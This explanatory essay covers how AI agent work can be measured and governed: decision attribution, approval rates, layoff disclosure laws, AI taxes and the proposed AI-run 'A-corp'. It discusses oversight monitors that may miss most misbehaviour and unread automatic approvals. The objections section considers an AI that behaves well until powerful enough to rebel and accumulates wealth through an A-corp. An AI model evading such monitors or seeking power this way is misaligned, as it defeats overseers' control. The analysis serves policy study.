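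Even the separate shares give every decision the same weight. If a user settles nine details of a website's layout and Claude decides to store customers' passwords without encryption, the user is credited with 90% of the decisions, even though Claude's decision could ruin the business.

Anthropic also counted the actions Claude takes between messages. A typical session has about four exchanges, and each user message leads to around 10 actions, occasionally more than 100. Claude took about eight actions per message when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

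When one message sets off many actions, the user may be directing the AI well rather than giving up control. The model also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Novices' messages typically set off about five actions and 600 words of output, while experts' messages set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts can probably hand over more at once because they know exactly what to ask for and what to check. Sessions with users rated intermediate or above were also about twice as likely as novices' sessions to end in verified success (28–33% against 15%), which required evidence such as passing tests.

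These results cover only sessions in which a person took part. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of activity and is presumably where agents make the most decisions unobserved. The attributions are also hard to verify, so an accountant couldn't yet audit the 70% figure as she would a wage bill. The classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but many sessions are too long and complex for human readers to label reliably.

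### When people approve nearly everything

Many firms limit their agents' authority by requiring approval, and could report how often it is granted. Approval rates tend to be very high. At Anthropic, an automated monitor gives the approval, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions (roughly 21,000 out of a billion), according to Mint. The agents may have behaved well almost all the time, or the monitor may have missed most of what it should have stopped, and the approval rate would be the same either way.

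People see very little of this activity. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week afterwards, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two in every 1,000 transcripts, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People see about one in every one to two million of these through this system. At that volume, the average run would last three to six minutes, well below the earlier estimate of 30.

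Approval by people is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a firm's agents propose 10,000 payments a day and staff approve 99% of them.

| | Careful reviewers | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments the agents propose | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong payments the reviewers stop | 100 | 100 |
| Payments approved | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Wrong payments that go out | None | 400 |

The approval rate is 99% in both columns. A lower rate would also be inconclusive, because BNY's reviewers once kept rejecting correct answers out of habit.

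The firm can find out which column it is in by planting errors. If it adds 50 payments that it knows are wrong, careful reviewers should stop all 50 and careless ones about 10. The payment system has to block the planted payments in case a reviewer approves them. The errors should resemble those that agents make, because even careless reviewers would catch obvious ones.

The time reviewers have for each decision is another clue. If five people review 10,000 payments in an eight-hour day, they have about 14 seconds for each. That may be enough to compare two numbers, but not to read a contract. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. A firm in that position can hire more reviewers, let work wait, review only the riskiest changes, or have people review faster. Faster review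 keeps the approval rate high but makes each approval less reliable.

A firm should also report what one approval covers. A Claude Code user who sends one message may set off 100 actions, and users can let the software approve actions automatically. If the firm counts automatic approvals as human ones, it can report that people approved every action when nobody looked at most of them.

Unread approvals also change the comparison between the two firms with 100 agents. The drafting firm's agents have no formal authority to commit the firm, because staff send every letter. But if staff send 20,000 letters a day without reading them, the agents can promise a customer a refund or accept a supplier's new price, and the firm may have to honor those commitments.

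## What would laws and proposals make firms report?

The EU makes online platforms report automated decisions, but the main US laws and bills on AI and jobs require firms to report on the people who lose their work. Tax proposals use other measures, such as tokens, revenue and electricity.

### New York's unchecked box

New York asks employers filing a mass layoff notice to mark a checkbox if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, to name the technology, according to the National Law Review. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, and none attributed its layoffs to automation, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026).

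Either AI played no part in any of these layoffs or some employers didn't report it. If each company had a 5% chance of having cut jobs partly because of AI, and all answered honestly, the chance of 160 unmarked boxes would be about one in 3,700 (0.95¹⁶⁰).

Employers do blame AI in public. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites figures from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts. US employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. A chief executive may impress investors by mentioning AI in an announcement, but marking a box on a government form mostly leads to questions, so the announcements may exaggerate AI's role while the notices understate it.

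Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox will achieve little until the state explains what counts and whether employers have to answer. A bill published by the New York State Senate would amend the layoff notice law to require disclosure. But a firm that cuts 200 jobs after a merger, a bad year and a new AI system would still have to decide whether AI was a cause.

### California, Connecticut and Congress

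California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires more detail when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". According to National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026), the employer must report how many layoffs automation caused, in which occupations and places, which job functions it will automate, and with what type of technology. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to that article, though Giella gives July 2027.

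In California, an employer that fails to give a required notice may owe back pay and a penalty of up to $500 a day. But National Law Review's *New California Laws Regulate Employers' Use of AI in the Workplace* (2026) points out that SB 951 gives no guidance on when automation is a "substantial" cause. It may therefore be hard to prove that a notice left something out. The mass layoff rules also apply only when 50 or more people lose their jobs at a site with at least 75. A firm that stops replacing people who leave, as Klarna largely did, could shrink from 1,000 staff to 700 without filing anything.

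Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to state in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, according to Giella.

The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced in November 2025, would cover more than layoffs. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on jobs to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would publish the results, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025). CIO Dive reports that the draft covered public companies and gave them 30 days after each quarter to report. Representatives Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version in June 2026. Giella still described the legislation as pending on 3 December.

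A bipartisan Senate bill would require companies to report layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining due to AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. A firm that laid off 100 clerks and hired 60 engineers because of AI would have to report both numbers. Counting unfilled positions would capture some of the jobs that disappear without a layoff, but it might miss the 6,000 hires that ServiceNow says it avoided, because a job that management never creates is never listed as vacant.

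None of these laws and bills would require firms to report how many AI agents they have, though another jurisdiction may have such a rule. Leaving the number out from these makes sense because a state that wants to help people who lose their jobs needs to know who they are and what work they did.

### Taxes on tokens, computing and robots

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, so the government could lose a lot of revenue if AI replaced many workers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible responses. Employers would pay a robot tax or a layoff tax. AI companies and business users would pay a token tax, while data center operators and cloud providers would pay taxes on electricity or cloud computing. None of the 34 headings is a tax per agent. Lawmakers could write a robot tax that way, but they would then have to define an agent.

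*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a House bill in August 2026 to tax major AI companies. Each company would pay the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies. Those rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less and increase as unemployment rises.

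If T is the value of a company's tokens and R is its taxable revenue, the token tax comes to more when

0.02 × T > 0.03 × R, or T > 1.5 × R.

If a company sells all its tokens at full price, their market value roughly equals its revenue, so it would pay the revenue tax. The token tax could be larger for a company that gives away many tokens or uses them itself. Suppose a company sells $10 billion worth of tokens and gives away or uses another $8 billion worth. The token tax would be $360 million (2% of $18 billion) and the revenue tax $300 million (3% of $10 billion), so the company would pay the token tax. This assumes that the bill counts free and internal tokens and values them at the market price. Both taxes would raise less if prices fell faster than use grew.

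Other proposals in Congress are not based on tokens. Senator Elizabeth Warren would base part of a tax on the energy that data centers consume. Senator Bernie Sanders would levy a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans shares in the companies. His plan would require valuing the three companies but not measuring how much work AI does.

The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, proposed an international token tax in August 2026. The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) reports the institute's warning that a country acting alone would put its own businesses at a disadvantage, because foreign rivals wouldn't pay the tax. Britain would also have to ask developers in the United States and China to let it audit them continuously.

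| Measure | Latest status | What the firm reports or pays tax on |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff question | In use since 2025 | Whether automation contributed to layoffs |
| Connecticut's layoff notices | In force since October 2026 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI |
| California's SB 951 | Signed, probably in force from January 2027 | Layoffs that automation substantially caused |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Pending in Congress in December 2026 | Layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining due to AI |
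| House tax on AI companies | Introduced in August 2026 | Token value or AI revenue |
| British think tank's token tax | Proposal, August 2026 | Tokens |

### Merging 1,000 agents into one

If a government charged firms $1,000 a year for each configured agent, a firm with 1,000 agents would owe $1 million a year. The firm could combine them into one agent that stores all 1,000 sets of instructions, reads each task, picks the right set and starts an instance. It would then owe $1,000 a year, and its AI would do the same work.

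The merger could also make the firm less secure. Even if each of the 1,000 agents had only the permissions it needed, the merged agent would need all of those permissions, so an attacker who took over its login could reach every system the separate agents used. The firm could avoid this by restricting each role separately, as BNY does with its copies, but the levy gives it no incentive to do so.

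Other levies are harder to avoid. In each row of this table, the firm starts with a $1 million bill and gets the same work from its AI after the change.

| Levy | Original bill | What the firm changes | New bill | What a third party could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per configured agent | 1,000 agents | It merges them into one | $1,000 | Only the firm's own list |
| $1 per million tokens | 1 trillion tokens | It switches to a model whose average token covers 25% more text | $800,000 | The supplier's records, if the firm rents its model |
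| 10 cents per chip-hour | 10 million chip-hours | It rents chips that are twice as fast | $500,000 | The cloud provider's records |
| $10,000 per job lost to AI | 100 jobs | It blames 90 of the layoffs on a reorganization | $100,000 | That the jobs ended, but not why |

Merging agents does little to reduce the bill from a token tax, because the merged agent still has to read and write the text for every task. But the tax authority would have to define a token, since developers decide how their models split up text and could make tokens longer to reduce the tax. Taxing the value of tokens instead would avoid this problem, but a supplier could then bundle "free" tokens with other software. The law would also have to specify whether cached input counts, since it can make up most of an agent's tokens.

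A levy on computing has similar weaknesses. Charging by the number of operations would stop firms from avoiding the levy by using faster chips, but somebody would have to count the operations. Electricity is easier to measure, because the utility already has a meter at the data center. However, a data center may serve thousands of customers, some of whom may not use AI. Taxing its electricity could work well as a tax on data centers, but it can't show how much AI any one firm uses. A firm could also escape the levy by renting computing abroad.

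The levy on lost jobs has the opposite problem. Payroll records and unemployment claims can confirm that 100 people lost their jobs, but evidence of the reason comes largely from managers. New York's employers left the box unmarked when the only consequence of marking it was some embarrassment, so a charge of $10,000 per job is unlikely to make them more forthcoming. Taxing every layoff would remove the need to establish the cause, but it would also penalize a firm that had just lost its biggest customer.

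### A company that AIs run

Someone harmed by an AI agent needs to know who owes them compensation more than how many agents were involved. Arbel and colleagues designed the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to make that clear. It is a legal entity owned by identified humans and run by AIs. Like an ordinary company, it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

To set up an A-corp, the owners would disclose their names, and later changes of ownership would take effect only once publicly recorded. The A-corp would get a unique number and a digital certificate that works with a pair of keys. An AI chosen as manager would hold the private key, a secret code for signing the A-corp's actions. A public registry would hold the matching public key, which anyone could use to check a signature but not to forge one.

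The manager can give other AIs limited permits, which it can cancel at any time. If Claude managed an A-corp in the home internet story, it could let one of its 17 copies inspect the network settings but not change them, and let another spend up to $100. When the second copy tried to buy something, the seller's software would check its permit and signature, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. If the price were $150, the check would fail and the sale would be blocked.

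An action legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. The A-corp would also be responsible for every action that carries its certificate, whichever AI took it, whereas an ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by arguing that an employee acted outside her job.

Suppose the firm with 10,000 tasks a day ran its three agents through one A-corp with $500,000 in assets. If an instance broke a contract, the supplier could look up the A-corp, sue it and find out who owned it. Investigators could trace the signature to the permit that authorized the action. The registry would list one entity whether the firm started 10,000 instances that day or 50,000, so neither the supplier nor the court would have to count the instances.

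If a firm merged three A-corps with $500,000 each to shorten the list, a large claim over an invoice could take the money that its other agents relied on. Firms would be more tempted to split A-corps than to merge them. A firm could put its riskiest agents in an A-corp with $1,000. If those agents did $2 million in damage, the owners would normally lose no more than the $1,000 under the limited liability that Arbel and colleagues favor.

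Arbel and colleagues respond that registration and capital costs would discourage firms from creating too many A-corps, and that courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital or hides fraud. Owners would also be liable for wrongdoing they ordered. But a victim would have to go to court to find out whether she could collect from the owner. Requiring A-corps to hold a minimum amount of capital or carry insurance would probably protect her better.

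### Would scarce resources make an A-corp coherent?

Arbel and colleagues also want the law to deter AIs directly, which requires thick identity. They think A-corps would develop stable, coherent goals by themselves, without anyone having to identify each AI's goals.

The argument is that an AI needs money and above all computing power, whatever its goals, because it can't run without computing power. The A-corp owns both. If a manager shares its key with an AI that has different goals, that AI may spend the A-corp's money on something else, or break the law and leave the A-corp liable. The manager therefore has good reason to give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals. Suppose one instance of Claude wants to book a flight to Istanbul and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the other compare taxi fares but not buy plane tickets.

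Some managers will choose badly. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp with rival managers to spend all its money, run out of computing power and close. The surviving A-corps would be those whose managers share goals, and a fine would deter these A-corps as it deters a company.

This depends on the AIs caring what happens to the A-corp after their task ends. An instance that exists for six minutes to check one invoice may have no reason to care if the A-corp goes bankrupt next month. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation to show that language models change their behavior when legal penalties change. That is some evidence, but models may respond differently when they control real money.

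The human owners could also undermine the incentive. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that owners might withdraw all the money as dividends and close the A-corp, though the owners might let a successful AI manager spend some of it on its own goals. If the AIs expect to lose the money anyway, a fine won't deter them much.

Failure doesn't necessarily eliminate harmful A-corps either. One that cheats customers and hides it well may outlast an honest competitor. Each A-corp that fails may also hurt somebody first, so relying on failure is a poor safeguard against a single catastrophe.

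### Objections to the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues argue that AIs need only act as if they pursue goals for penalties to work on them. This is their reply to readers who object that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain.

A more serious worry is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to do great harm, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power by letting it build up wealth. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and seize what an A-corp owns. They also argue that an AI that can earn money lawfully has less to gain from rebelling, and that other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would have reason to help stop it. I expect this last safeguard would be weak if most A-corps used the same few models, because they might all rebel at once. Arbel and colleagues do suggest that voters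 could require developers to train models in different ways.

Successful A-corps might also control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that someone will receive the profits from automation in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors. This depends on voters keeping their political influence as A-corps and their owners get richer.

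The paper says it will also address single catastrophic harms and criminals who switch identities, but its chapter on objections discusses neither in detail. A criminal could abandon an A-corp as soon as investigators noticed it and start another through a different owner.

The closest existing model for an A-corp is the decentralized autonomous organization, which software rules can govern in place of human managers. Wyoming and Tennessee have passed laws recognizing these organizations. Many of them use blockchains, which can let participants stay anonymous, whereas an A-corp would have to name its owners.

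### Registering agents to find the person responsible

A registry can help investigators without turning AIs into legal entities. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving identifiers to individual instances, such as a single chat session, and attaching information that helps others decide how to deal with them. The firm with 10,000 tasks a day would need 10,000 identifiers a day, or 50,000 if it gave one to each subagent run. Neither number would measure the firm's AI labor, but a bank that received a suspicious payment request from an instance could use its identifier to find out whom to call.

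The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems. It too would help people find the company behind a system, but they couldn't use it to add up AI work because it lists systems rather than running copies.

Merging agents does far less damage to a registry of this kind than to a levy. Investigators can trace an entry to the firm whether it registers 1,000 agents or one agent with 1,000 roles, though they would still need the firm's logs to find out which role went wrong. To avoid responsibility, a firm would have to leave its agents unregistered, which others can catch if they check credentials before doing business.

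Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough firms would register voluntarily. Some people harmed by AI, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never have a chance to check its credentials. A dishonest agent can lie, a money launderer may prefer an anonymous partner, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require AI agents to present credentials when they take significant actions, and require businesses to check those credentials. A business that didn't check might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

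Governments could start with finance, health care and critical infrastructure. A shop would learn only that the agent's credentials were valid, as it does with a credit card, but investigators could identify the agent's owner if something went wrong.

These checks would miss agents that work only inside a firm and agents that log in with an employee's password. Activity by the second kind would be recorded under the employee's name, though the employee may not be the right person to hold responsible.

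Registration should also be free or cost every firm the same amount. If each entry cost $1,000, the firm with 1,000 agents would again have a reason to merge them into one.
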